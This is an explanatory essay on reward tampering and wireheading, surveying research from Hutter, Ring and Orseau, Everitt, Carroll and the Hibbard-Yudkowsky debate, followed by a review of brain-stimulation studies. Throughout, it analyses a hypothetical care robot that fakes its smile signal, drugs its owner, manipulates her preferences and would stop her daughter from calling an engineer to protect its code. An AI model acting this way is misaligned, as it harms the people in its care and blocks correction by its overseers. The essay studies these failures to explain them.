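Marcus Hutter raised the general problem in his 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. The book describes AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that picks the actions it expects to bring the most reward in any environment. AIXI needs far too much computation to run. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an article on the same theory, Hutter warns that sufficiently intelligent agents may increase their reward by psychologically manipulating or threatening the people who give it. He thinks any intelligence superior to ours could do this, not just AIXI.

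Hutter concedes that AIXI might hack its reward directly where there are no people to manipulate and the reward serves the agent's survival. He expects it to resist, because hacking would probably not help it survive, and he compares this to how most people avoid hard drugs.

Daniel Dewey argued more broadly in *Learning What to Value* (2011) that reinforcement learning in the real world can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, and that this goal does not match human goals. Bill Hibbard, who had proposed rewarding machines for human happiness, came to agree that his plan had this flaw. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he cites Hutter and Dewey and concedes that an AI rewarded for people's long-term life satisfaction would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He considers the better-known objection, that the AI would fill the galaxy with tiny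 smiling faces, mistaken and now moot.

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) models this worry. Its agent resembles AIXI, and the agent's world contains a "delusion box", which stands for any mechanism that lets an agent change its own inputs. Observations from the outside world pass through the box before they reach the agent. The box initially leaves them unchanged, but at every step the agent both acts in the world and writes a small program for the box. Because the reward is part of the observation, the agent can program the box to replace the reward with 1, the maximum.

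The agent doesn't know at first whether such a box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r̄ its average reward if the box exists and it leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least P per step, since the box pays 1 if it is there. Not using it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), on the generous assumption that a world without a box would pay full reward. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once

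P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

For Joan's companion, which earns 0.6 honestly, the threshold is 1/1.4, or about 71 per cent. If Joan's life were so good that the companion already earned 0.95, the threshold would rise to about 95 per cent, because an agent that does well honestly has less to gain from cheating.

Ring and Orseau compared this agent with three others. The first pursues a fixed goal, defined by what it observes, and the second tries to predict its inputs correctly. Both also use the box, because the first can program it to show the goal achieved and the second to produce a perfectly predictable sequence. The third seeks knowledge, and it does not keep using the box, because inputs it wrote itself teach it nothing about the world.

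The argument depends on the strong assumptions that the agents are ideal and not computable, that they have already explored enough to suspect that the box exists, that nothing outside can read the box's program, and that the agents cannot die. Ring and Orseau then relaxed the last assumption by letting the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, an agent whose reward the box has fixed at 1 can lose reward only if something rewrites its code. The best strategy for a reward maximiser is then the same as that of an agent that aims only to preserve its own code.

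This complicates Hutter's comparison with hard drugs. A drug user's judgment suffers, but Ring and Orseau's agent changes only the reward and still receives accurate information about everything else. A companion that had fixed its own score at 1 could still see Joan's daughter picking up the phone to call an engineer, and would have a reason to stop her.

### Tampering with the program and tampering with the camera

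*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses "reward tampering" for an agent's inappropriate interference with the process that produces its reward. The paper separates tampering with the reward function, the program that turns data into reward, from tampering with the data it receives. Altering Joan's decoder changes the program, while the photograph changes the data. Other writers often call such behaviour "wireheading", a word that also refers to stimulating the brain's pleasure centres with electrodes.

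Their example is an agent on a small grid that pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds and no rocks. In the first version, stepping on certain squares switches the reward for diamonds or for rocks between −1 and +1. An agent that maximises reward sets both to +1 and delivers both diamonds and rocks. In the second version, stepping on a square adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, like a picture taped over part of a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by covering its whole view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

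Everitt and colleagues analyse such cases with causal diagrams, in which arrows run from the agent's actions through their effects to the reward. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause it and the event increases the reward. If no path of arrows leads from the action through the camera to the reward, the agent cannot gain reward by interfering with the camera. Even if there is a path, tampering may gain the agent nothing. The companion, for example, would have no reason to alter a decoder that already gave everything the highest score. Everitt and colleagues therefore claim only that a standard reinforcement learning agent *may* have an instrumental goal to tamper.

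The companion's incentive to put a photograph over the lens depends on how many cameras it has. If it finds its way around with the same camera that films Joan, covering the lens leaves it unable to see where it is going. If the designer gives it a separate camera for her face, it can cover that one and still get around, so the incentive is stronger.

It can also be hard to say where tampering begins. Everitt and colleagues allow for some normal variation between the world and the data, as when a robot turns its head, and count only changes beyond the intended range as tampering. Opening the curtains so that the camera catches more of Joan's smiles is probably within that range. Keeping her in the one chair where the light flatters her is harder to judge.

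The analysis assumes that the agent can freely choose its actions and optimises its reward in the same world where a program computes that reward. It therefore fits a robot that keeps learning in Joan's house better than one that learned from a fixed set of recordings. Everitt and colleagues still expect many of the results to apply to the second kind of robot in some form.

The companion may not learn from experience that people wanted Joan to be happy, not a high number in a memory chip. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) explain why in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. When people send a reward to show that they like something about the world, an advanced agent has to work out what pleased them, and it may conclude that it was the sending of the reward. No observation can refute that. On ordinary days, the smile and the score rise together, which fits both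 the theory that Joan's happiness counts and the theory that only the score does. If the companion tested them by holding up a photograph, the score would rise without the smile, and the result would favour the second theory.

### Agents that can change what people want

Joan's tastes can change, and the companion can change them, but most reinforcement learning theory assumes a single, fixed reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model such changes by giving a person a different reward function for each state of mind, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's actions can move the person from one state to another. The designer then has to decide which state's reward function to use when evaluating the agent's behaviour.

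One answer is to count each moment as the person judges it at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward, and it closely resembles Kahneman's sum of moments. In their example, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates every later exposure at +100. After three exposures the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and it grows with each further exposure. Any agent that plans more than two steps ahead will therefore convert Bob, even though he did not want this and would have said so.

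A theorem extends the example. Suppose a person has two possible reward functions, and that a particular action always moves them from the first to the second, with no way back. If the best long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best one without it, an agent that maximises real-time reward will make the change, provided that it plans far enough ahead. Say that talking Joan out of her piano ambitions costs the companion ten days at zero, after which it scores 0.8 a day instead of 0.6. Over H days, without discounting, persuasion pays if

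0.8 × (H − 10) > 0.6 × H

which holds for any H above 40.

A short horizon prevents this plan but can encourage others. In another of the paper's examples, a recommender system that plans only one step ahead always chooses clickbait, because it gets the most engagement immediately. With a longer horizon, the system avoids clickbait because it makes users stop trusting the recommendations. Similarly, a companion that counted only today's reward would not attempt the ten-day takeover of the decoder, but it would compliment Joan whenever that would make her smile, even if she were sick of compliments by the end of the month. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

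Letting the person judge everything at the end is worse, because the agent then needs only to make them content when they judge. Letting the person judge everything from the start has a different fault, although it seems safer. Derek, for example, wants above all to be a poet but will dislike the life once he has it. An assistant that serves the original Derek would make him a poet and keep him one indefinitely, even though he was unhappy.

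Carroll and colleagues compared eight such standards, and each one either rewarded objectionable influence or was too cautious to be much use. The strictest lets an agent act only in ways that every reachable version of the person would prefer to the agent doing nothing. Under this rule the companion could probably repair Joan's hearing aid but could not talk her out of the piano, and Bob's recommender could do nothing. The paper assumes that the designer knows the reward functions and how they change, and its tiny examples prove that these failures can happen but don't show how often they would.

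Watching people's choices instead of their smiles would not solve the problem. *Heroin model* describes an AI that learns a person's preferences from their behaviour and treats those preferences as a fixed fact about the past. The AI can force heroin on the person or leave them alone, and the person may then seek out the drug or avoid it. If the person becomes addicted, they seek it strongly, and the AI treats the craving as evidence that they wanted heroin all along.

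### Would training produce such an agent?

These results describe agents that find the best available strategy, but a program that learns by trial and error often doesn't find it. Suppose the companion has ten options on each of the ten days of the takeover, and only one of them continues the work on the decoder. An agent that chose at random would complete all ten steps about once in ten billion attempts, and each partial attempt would have lowered its score. Flattery takes one sentence and earns reward the same day. A simple learner is therefore much more likely to learn to flatter than to rewrite its decoder. Carroll and colleagues make the related point that an agent cannot carry out an N-step scheme in training if its horizon is shorter than N.

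An agent that doesn't plan can still tamper with its reward signal. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) cites a robotic gripper that learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be holding the object. Learners can tamper even when tampering isn't the best strategy. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested a standard learner on a homeostatic reward, which rewards an agent for keeping some quantity at a healthy level. The researchers proved a limit on the total reward the signal could give, yet the learner still came to favor an action that produced reward and did nothing for the task. They attribute this to the learner rather than to the strategy that would maximize the signal.

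Language models may not need to discover a trick by chance, because they can read about it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented documents that changed their beliefs about what a grader rewards, so that the grader's preferences conflicted with what users or developers wanted. Models sided with the grader more often as reinforcement learning went on. In a model that the researchers had deliberately trained to exploit its rewards, behaviour shifted towards the grader's preferences by 86 per cent on average, against 33 per cent in the unmodified model. Because that training was deliberate, the 86 per cent figure is weak evidence of how often ordinary training produces such behaviour. But the rise during reinforcement learning gives some reason to doubt that agents simply won't care about reward.

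The tendency could also outlast the reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that a trained agent keeps acting to get the rewards it learned to anticipate, even if nobody sends them any more. If so, Joan's companion would still try to make her smile after her family disconnected the smile camera.

### Faking the signal and inducing the feeling

The photograph raises Joan's score from 0.40 to 0.95 but leaves her pleasure at 0.40. The photograph, the forced smile and the altered decoder all fake the signal. Faking is a failure of measurement, and a hedonist condemns it as firmly as anyone else, since Joan is no happier and, with the forced smile, less happy. Better measurement would help, and somebody could ask Joan how she feels, inspect the decoder or put the camera out of the robot's reach.

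The drug in her tea raises her pleasure to 0.95 and her score to 0.90. Her smile is real and the decoder scores it correctly, so none of those precautions would catch the drugging. Anyone who objects must either point to the consequences, such as addiction or a worse week afterward, or argue that something other than pleasure matters.

Better instruments make inducing pleasure more attractive relative to faking it. If the designer replaced the camera with a perfect, tamper-proof hedonimeter, Joan's score would always equal her felt pleasure, and the three faking routes would drop to the bottom of the table. Improving her life would score 0.70, but the drug would score 0.95, so the companion would switch from the photograph to the drug.

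Whether the drug counts as reward tampering depends on what the designer intended. Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more likes, and they say this would be tampering if the algorithms' task is to offer useful content. A designer who wanted the companion to be useful around the house could call the tea tampering too. If the designer is a hedonist and the intended task is Joan's pleasure, the program and its data are sound and the robot has done its job. Everitt and colleagues set aside whether the reward is the right one.

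An agent that changes a person may produce real happiness or only the signal. Hibbard's 2012 admission concerned people who would really be satisfied, only more easily. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) warns that his earlier plan to reward the recognition of happiness in faces, voices and body language may lead agents to alter people so that they express more happiness. If Joan merely picks up a habit of smiling, the companion has faked the signal. If she is truly content without the piano, her pleasure has risen to 0.85, and a hedonist has to rank that above the 0.70 she would get from the hearing aid and the choir. Carroll and colleagues' worry about Bob still applies to her, because the Joan who wanted to play would have refused the change. A hedonist can't object on that ground, and would have to show that Joan or somebody else ends up with less pleasure than they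 could have had.

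## Would a more intelligent agent understand what was meant?

A more intelligent agent would probably understand what people meant, but that understanding alone would not make it act accordingly. Critics of Hibbard's plan to reward machines for human happiness have made this point since 2003, and he and others have replied that no truly intelligent machine would make such a crude mistake.

### Hibbard's proposal

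In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for computer graphics specialists, Hibbard (2001) expected people to build intelligent machines within about a hundred years and far more intelligent ones soon afterwards. He doubted that laws like Isaac Asimov's, which forbid robots to harm people, would keep anyone safe, because laws are ambiguous and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes".

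He wanted to give the machines something like love instead. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more complex ones as a source of reward, positive when people are happy and negative when they are not. The complex machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness and treat the predictions as reward, so that they would pursue more than immediate happiness.

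Hibbard saw some of the dangers. A machine that maximised average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people, so he wanted it to value each person separately, as a mother values each of her children. He would reward a machine when people wanted its company, but not simply for being with them, because some people want to be left alone. He did not ask what besides a happy person might set off the recogniser.

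### Euphoride and mannequins

In May 2003, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked on a mailing list whether a more intelligent agent would understand what was meant. He was a researcher at the Singularity Institute, which studied how to make future AI safe. Hibbard (2003) quotes him in his reply. Yudkowsky wrote that Hibbard's recogniser would be satisfied by a drug he called "euphoride", or by enormous numbers of tiny mannequins. He said the system would seem to work until it was powerful enough to replace people.

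Hibbard answered that a machine like that would not be intelligent, because an intelligent mind builds a model of the world and uses it to predict the long-term effects of its actions. Its model would connect happiness with friends, freedom, a loving family and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. He compared this to a baby, who at first loves its mother for warmth and milk and later values much more about her. He said that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him, but he had never thought of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

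In Hibbard's comparison with his wife, he already cares about her and uses the sound to judge how she is. For a machine whose reward is the sound itself, she is one way of producing it, and a machine with a good model of the world would know that the tape recorder is another. A learner may come to value the cause of a signal more than the signal, as babies evidently do, but Hibbard gave no reason to expect reinforcement to have that effect in a machine.

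### Telling a smiley from a face

The better-known version of the objection appears in the book chapter *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008). Suppose engineers train a neural network to distinguish smiling faces from frowning ones and use its output as the reward for a very powerful machine. If the network also classifies a tiny picture of a smiley as a smile, the machine might fill the galaxy with molecular smileys.

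Yudkowsky had circulated a draft in 2006, and Hibbard objected within days. In his first response, Hibbard (2006) complained that Yudkowsky had assumed a poor implementation. He argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build a recogniser more accurate than any person. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he called the scenario contradictory because the machine is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but can't tell a smiley from a human face.

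Yudkowsky (2006) replied that the machine can't review its code and reject it if it seems wrong: "The AI *is* the code." A second email, six days later, separates two abilities that Hibbard had treated as one. Telling a smiley from a face is trivial because the two images have different pixels, but neither image determines whether the reward counts both as smiles.

The usual formula for a reward-maximising agent shows why knowing the difference doesn't help:

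value of an action = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome × its reward)

A more intelligent agent estimates probabilities better, but its rewards stay the same. Joan's companion robot earns 0.60 a day by improving her life and would earn 0.95 by taping her photograph over the lens. Suppose that it earns nothing if the decoder rejects the photograph. A less intelligent robot that gives the trick a 50 per cent chance of working values it at 0.475, so it goes on improving her life. A more intelligent robot that is 99 per cent sure values the trick at about 0.94, so it tapes up the photograph. It knows that the photograph isn't Joan, but that knowledge doesn't change the calculation. It cheats because it understands the decoder better.

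Hibbard could reply that the recogniser, as well as the robot, could distinguish a photograph from a person. This is the better reading of his 2006 argument, and a recogniser that rejected every photograph would remove the robot's incentive to use them. But it is hard to make sure the recogniser rejects everything it should.

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Magical Categories* explains the difficulty by counting. A tiny image of four pixels, each black or white, has 2⁴ = 16 versions. A rule for "smile" classifies each version as a smile or not, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules. If a person labels ten of the 16 images, 2⁶ = 64 rules still fit every label, because each of the other six images could be classified either way. For a black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels, the number of possible images is 2 to the power of 65,536, and the number of rules is 2 to the power of that number. No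 collection of labelled photographs could single out the rule the designer had in mind. Which rule the learner picks from those that fit the labels depends on its built-in preference for some rules over others, which researchers call inductive bias.

He illustrates this with a story about US Army researchers who trained a network to find camouflaged tanks. It passed their tests but failed for the Pentagon, because the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and the network had learned to recognise clouds. Yudkowsky says he never traced the story to an original source, so it is weak evidence.

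The counting argument is weaker than it may seem, because it applies just as well to a child learning the word "dog", and children do learn it. Some biases evidently match ours closely enough for ordinary cases. Unusual cases are still in doubt, and they matter more here than in most uses of image recognition, because an agent rewarded by the recogniser has a reason to look for them. The molecular smileys are one guess about what it would find. Yudkowsky had good grounds for saying that nobody could rule such a thing out, but much weaker grounds for predicting it.

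Yudkowsky added that even a recogniser that classified every human face as Hibbard would wouldn't be enough, because the machine could wire real faces into permanent smiles.

### Would "life satisfaction" be safer than smiles?

Hibbard had already changed the design. In 2004 he proposed that the machine keep relearning what happiness looks like, based on whether people agreed with it, instead of relying on a fixed recogniser. In 2006 he added rules for combining many people's happiness into one reward, such as counting the dead as maximally unhappy.

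That rule does what he wanted. Suppose nine people score 0.8 and one scores 0.1, for an average of 0.73. If the unhappy person died and dropped out of the calculation, the average would rise to 0.80, which is the incentive Hibbard warned about in 2001. If the dead stay in the average with a score of 0, it falls to 0.72. But none of these rules for adding up scores affects how a machine gets a high score from someone who is alive.

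Robin Lee Powell, another member of the mailing list, wrote at once that after finding people's pleasure centres, the machine would just leave them switched on. Hibbard answered that the machine should aim for long-term life satisfaction rather than immediate pleasure, and Powell wrote that it could then switch on the "satisfaction centers" instead. Hibbard (2006) replied that most people would not see long-term life satisfaction in someone whose pleasure centres were permanently on, but would see it in someone who is active, does meaningful work and has love in their life. He wrote that the machine would recognise it in the same way.

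Hibbard's reply relies on a reason that a hedonist can't use, which is a problem for anyone who wants a hedonic reward. He excludes the person with the switched-on pleasure centres because of how they live, not because they feel too little pleasure.

### Bostrom's perverse instantiation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this kind of failure *perverse instantiation* in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The reading group *Superintelligence 12* summarizes it as an AI doing what people ask, but in an unforeseen and destructive way.

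His best-known example starts with the goal "make us smile". An AI could achieve this more efficiently by paralysing people's faces into a smile than by telling jokes. If the programmers forbade direct interference with the facial muscles, the AI could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they changed the goal to "make us happy", it could put electrodes in people's pleasure centres and keep them on a permanent "bliss loop", according to IEET, a think tank that discusses the ethics of new technology.

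In the first two cases the AI fakes the signal, and in the third it uses electrodes to induce the feeling. Each correction rules out one route and leaves the next easiest one open, as with the six routes open to Joan's companion. Three examples can't show that every correction would fail, and all three assume an AI that pursues a single short goal as far as it can. But they give a designer good reason to distrust a list of forbidden methods, because someone has to think of each method before the AI does.

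### Loosemore's objection

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) attacked all stories of this kind. His title refers to a *New Yorker* article in which the psychologist Gary Marcus imagined a computer that is told to maximise human pleasure and puts everyone on a dopamine drip. In another story he attacked, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, people are rewired to be happiest sitting in jars.

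Loosemore imagines the programmers telling the machine that its reasoning can go wrong and that the drip plan is an example, caused by a design error. The story works only if the machine replies that it doesn't care. But a superintelligent machine would know that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities may be off and that it often has to cut its calculations short. So it would be acting as if its conclusions could not be wrong while knowing that they could. He calls this assumption the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility" and thinks that any machine built on it would notice the contradiction and redesign itself.

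His critics reply that he has mixed up beliefs and goals. In *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, an online discussion of the paper, one critic describes a machine that listens to the protest, believes it and correctly concludes that its programmers regard the goal as a mistake. The machine continues the drip anyway, because its goal was to make people happy, not to do what the programmers wanted. The slogan for this reply, "the genie knows, but doesn't care", is older than Loosemore's paper. A chess program could likewise contain a perfect model of a child's wish to win, and would use that model to predict the child's next move.

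The reply rebuts the charge of contradiction, because a machine can doubt all its beliefs and still have no standard by which its final goal could be wrong.

Loosemore makes another argument, which doesn't depend on the contradiction, in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the paper. He argues that a machine willing to ignore such overwhelming evidence about the drip would probably have ignored evidence throughout its development, and asks how it would ever have become intelligent. But mistakes about physics or planning would reduce the machine's reward, so training would correct them. Disregarding the programmers' intentions would not reduce its reward as long as the reward and the intentions favored the same actions. Yudkowsky describes such a period in his contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), where the AI at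 first makes real people smile and the method appears to pass every test.

Loosemore has the stronger argument on one point. Yudkowsky had considered a machine that checks its plans with the programmers, and objected that a machine told to maximise their satisfaction might rewire their brains until they approved. Loosemore asks why it would do the rewiring before checking whether that was allowed. Yudkowsky's objection holds if approval is a quantity to maximise, but if every action needs approval beforehand, the machine must also ask before rewiring anyone's brain. The designers would still have to define what counts as an action and as a free answer, and build in this requirement before the machine is powerful enough to get round it.

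In the online discussion, Loosemore grants that some planning mechanisms would produce the crazy behaviour, but says that machines built that way would never become intelligent enough to be dangerous. He expects success from designs that weigh many soft constraints at once, as he thinks human brains do. Logical argument cannot settle which kinds of machine will turn out to be capable.

### What do present language models settle?

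Language models now understand this sort of instruction well. If asked how to make Joan happy, one might suggest a visit from her daughter or getting her hearing aid repaired. If asked whether putting a drug in her tea would do, it will very likely say no and explain why. Hibbard and Loosemore were right that a capable system would understand the ordinary meaning of "happy", and systems short of superintelligence already do.

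Programmers now have machines intelligent enough to explain what they meant, and can use one to judge the agent and assign its reward. This also weakens the argument, made by defenders of the genie slogan, that programmers have to write the goal before any such machine exists.

A judge that understands people can still fail once an agent is training against it. The ready-made judges tested for Echo-N1 kept rewarding a chatbot as its replies became strange, though they presumably had no trouble with ordinary conversation. Yudkowsky feared that training would find the cases a judge gets wrong, and this is a small, harmless example. Newer models may judge better, but the chatbots trained against them will also be better.

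A good answer about Joan's tea also doesn't show what a model would do if its reward depended on her smile. Chatbots follow instructions sensibly because their training rewarded sensible readings. If a company then trained the same model on smile scores, it would still understand what people meant, but different behaviour would earn reward. The models in Højmark and colleagues' experiments had the information about what people wanted but still drifted towards the grader's preferences, although that setting was artificial.

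Language models are also an imperfect test of Loosemore's hopes for soft constraints. They are neural networks without explicit rules of logic, so they are closer to the design he favoured, which he expected to be inherently stable, than to the one he attacked. But reinforcement learning adjusts all those soft constraints to increase a single number, which he wanted to avoid.

### The error Hibbard admitted

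Hibbard had withdrawn the proposal before Bostrom and Loosemore published. In a September 2012 note, he wrote that its real error was that the machine would make people easier to satisfy, not that it would make tiny smiling faces.

He is right that the errors differ. The recogniser misclassifies the smileys, so a better one would reject them. Modified people really are satisfied, so even an accurate recogniser would classify them that way. The error he admitted is therefore harder to repair, and a more intelligent machine would be better at exploiting it.

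Hibbard was less fair about who had warned him. The note credits Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey, but Yudkowsky's 2003 message had mentioned the drug before the mannequins, and Powell's 2006 objection was about the brain's own pleasure centres. Both described changes to people, which is close to what Hibbard conceded in 2012. He also calls the smiley argument moot, but it is moot only for a proposal he had given up. It still applies to anyone who trains a powerful agent on a smile detector.

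The change he made in 2004 would probably have made the error worse. He wanted the machine to keep relearning from people what happiness looks like, because people would change. If Joan's companion talked her out of the piano and then asked whether she was happy, she would say yes, and the machine would add her new contentment to its examples of happiness. A fixed recogniser might at least have kept applying the old standard to her. Hibbard replaced both versions with a different design, published the same year.

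## What happens when pleasure is produced by electrode or drug?

The drug in Joan's tea and the electrodes in Bostrom's bliss loop would both require a machine that could easily produce intense pleasure and sustain it. Since the 1950s, researchers have put electrodes into the brains of animals and patients. They could easily make a subject press a button over and over, but intense pleasure was harder to produce, and neither electrodes nor drugs have reliably sustained it. Researchers have also built machines that adjust a current or propose a drug dose in response to a measurement, but these are designed to treat illness, not to maximise pleasure.

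### Rats, then patients

In the early 1950s, James Olds implanted an electrode in a rat's brain and gave it quarter-second bursts of current while it wandered around an open space. He noticed by chance that the rat kept returning to the spot where it had received the last burst, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999). He and Peter Milner then let rats deliver the current to themselves by pressing a lever. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) showed that the current worked as a reward, and some rats pressed hundreds of times an hour to get it. *Brain stimulation and reward* (1979), a review of the next 25 years of work, reports that animals, including people, sometimes stimulate themselves to exhaustion.

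An electrode like this rewards the learner directly, without the food or company that usually brings the reward, but a rat can't tell anyone what the current feels like.

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, tested brain electrodes on people. He believed that schizophrenia was a disorder of emotion and that stimulating emotional regions of the brain might relieve it. According to *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders*, his patients felt pleasure when he stimulated the septal area, but the treatment did little for their illness, and complications such as infections and seizures were common.

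In 1963 Heath's group published an experiment on a 35-year-old man with electrodes in eight brain structures. The researchers labelled each electrode "rewarding" or "aversive" and gave him a lever and a button that activated them. They kept changing which electrode each control activated and how strongly, much as others had done with rats and dolphins. *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”*, an article on the ethics of brain stimulation, uses this experiment as its clear example of mind control.

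In Heath's most notorious experiment, in 1972, he and a colleague stimulated the septal area of a gay man, known as B-19, in an attempt to make him attracted to women. B-19 pressed a button to stimulate himself about 1,500 times in one three-hour session and protested when the researchers disconnected him. Critics have condemned the experiment's aim and the use of vulnerable psychiatric patients for such work.

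### The woman with the dial

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman who had an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. She could set the strength of the current with a dial. The stimulation also caused erotic sensations, and she came to use it compulsively.

At the worst point she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family. The finger she used on the dial developed a chronic ulcer, and she tampered with the device to get a stronger current. According to the report, quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), she sometimes begged for limits on her access to the stimulator, then demanded it back after a short break. In the last two years she also had frequent anxiety attacks and did almost nothing besides stimulate herself.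 Portenoy and colleagues concluded that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation, the use of implanted electrodes to alter brain activity.

Like Kahneman's patient with the two toasters, she shows that choices can be a poor guide to feelings. Her constant use of the dial suggests that she loved the stimulator, but her anxiety and her pleas for limits suggest that she didn't.

### Wanting and liking

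*Can they Feel?* summarises how the neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Morten Kringelbach explain such cases by dividing reward into three parts. "Liking" is the pleasure itself. "Wanting" is a pull, which may be unconscious, towards a reward. "Learning" covers the associations that past rewards leave behind. Liking and wanting usually go together, but different brain processes produce them.

To measure liking in a rat, researchers put something sweet or bitter in its mouth and record its facial reactions, some of which human infants and other primates share. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* (2026) describes using this test to look for "hotspots", small areas of the brain where a drug or other stimulus makes sweetness more pleasant. The method relies on reading faces, as the joke teller does, but a rat has no reason to fake a reaction out of politeness.

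*Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* reports an experiment that separates the two processes especially well. Researchers injected an opioid drug at different points in the shell of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward. In a hotspot of about one cubic millimetre, the drug tripled the rats' liking reactions to sugar. Everywhere else in the shell, it left those reactions unchanged or reduced them. Yet at every point, including those where it reduced liking reactions, the rats ate two to eight times as much as usual.

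Berridge concludes in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that the circuits for liking are small and fragile, while those for wanting are large and robust. The chemical messenger dopamine drives wanting. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* quotes a passage by Berridge and Terry Robinson saying that liking does not depend on dopamine.

Many of the famous "pleasure electrodes" may therefore have produced mostly craving. The brain's wanting circuits are larger than its pleasure circuits, so an electrode placed without a precise map is more likely to hit them. Animal evidence supports this. When Berridge and Elliot Valenstein stimulated the hypothalamus of rats in 1991, the rats ate greedily, but their faces showed no more enjoyment of the food than before. The human evidence is harder to interpret. Heath and his colleague wrote that B-19 was close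 to overwhelming euphoria, but his repeated pressing doesn't show this, because someone with a craving would press too.

Some electrodes seem to cause real pleasure. The best evidence is a case that the neurologist Matthis Synofzik and his colleagues described in their 2012 paper *How Happy Is Too Happy?*, the starting point for Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*. The patient was a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder and severe anxiety who had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens. Synofzik tried a series of voltages and asked him to rate his feelings out of 10 at each one. At one volt he rated his happiness at about 2. At four volts he rated it 10, felt no anxiety, and compared the feeling to being on drugs. At five volts it became too much for him and the anxiety returned.

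*What's in a "smile?"* (2004) describes how stimulating the same part of the brain produced euphoria and a smile on the side of the face opposite the electrode. But euphoria can be harmful. Haq, Foote and colleagues report that a young woman with OCD had a manic episode after stimulation in this area.

### Tolerance, withdrawal and the long-run sum

Even a drug that produces real pleasure may not keep doing so. The same dose has a weaker effect as the body adapts to it (tolerance), and stopping brings on roughly the opposite of the drug's effect (withdrawal). Someone who stops taking opioids, for example, may feel anxious, sore and miserable.

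Suppose that Joan's pleasure is 0.40 without the drug and 0.95 on the first day with it, and that the extra 0.55 shrinks by 2 per cent a day:

pleasure on day t = 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.98ᵗ

After 30 days her pleasure is down to 0.70, the level the companion could have reached by improving her life. After a year it is back at 0.40. The drug's total gain over all future days is 0.55 / 0.02 = 27.5 units. The hearing aid and the choir add 0.30 every day, so they overtake the drug's running total after 69 days and go on adding to theirs. (This assumes that Joan doesn't get used to the choir as well. If she does, the result depends on which gain fades faster.)

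The companion's choice depends on its daily discount factor. At 0.9, the drug's extra pleasure is worth about 4.7, compared with 3.0 for the better life, so the companion drugs the tea. At 0.99, the values are about 18.5 and 30, so it looks for a choir. The switch comes at about 0.977. Planning further ahead made the ten-day takeover of the decoder more attractive, but here it keeps the companion from drugging Joan.

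Withdrawal makes the drug harder to stop. Suppose that after a year on it, Joan's pleasure would drop to 0.10 on any day without a dose. Each dose now appears to be worth 0.30, the same as a better life, although it only returns her to where she started. A companion that plans a few days ahead would keep dosing her, because stopping would lower its reward at once and recovery would come later. Rewarding changes in mood, as with the chess companion, would be worse, because the companion could repeatedly let her sink into withdrawal and collect the reward for relieving it.

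Raising the dose restores the pleasure for a time. With opioids this is dangerous, because they also slow breathing, and tolerance to that effect tends to develop more slowly than tolerance to the pleasure.

Electrodes can lose their effect too. Two surgeons at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) tested continuous brain stimulation for chronic pain in 1972, and teams in several countries kept trying it for 50 years with the same short-lived results. UCSF's *From chronic pain to Parkinson’s, 4 ways DBS is changing care* reports that scientists came to suspect that the brain was getting used to the constant current. Two trials by the device maker Medtronic, with 196 and 50 patients, aimed to reduce pain by at least half in half the patients after a year. Neither did, according to *Electromagnetic neuromodulation for chronic pain* (2026).

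Tolerance is not inevitable, though. *Personalized, closed-loop deep brain stimulation for chronic pain* (2025) reports that a more recent system, which stimulates the brain in response to signals of pain, worked better than sham stimulation and that the benefit lasted up to three and a half years. A capable agent could likewise space out its doses or learn to block tolerance. The evidence shows that lasting pleasure is hard to produce with present methods, but not that it would be hard for a much better engineer.

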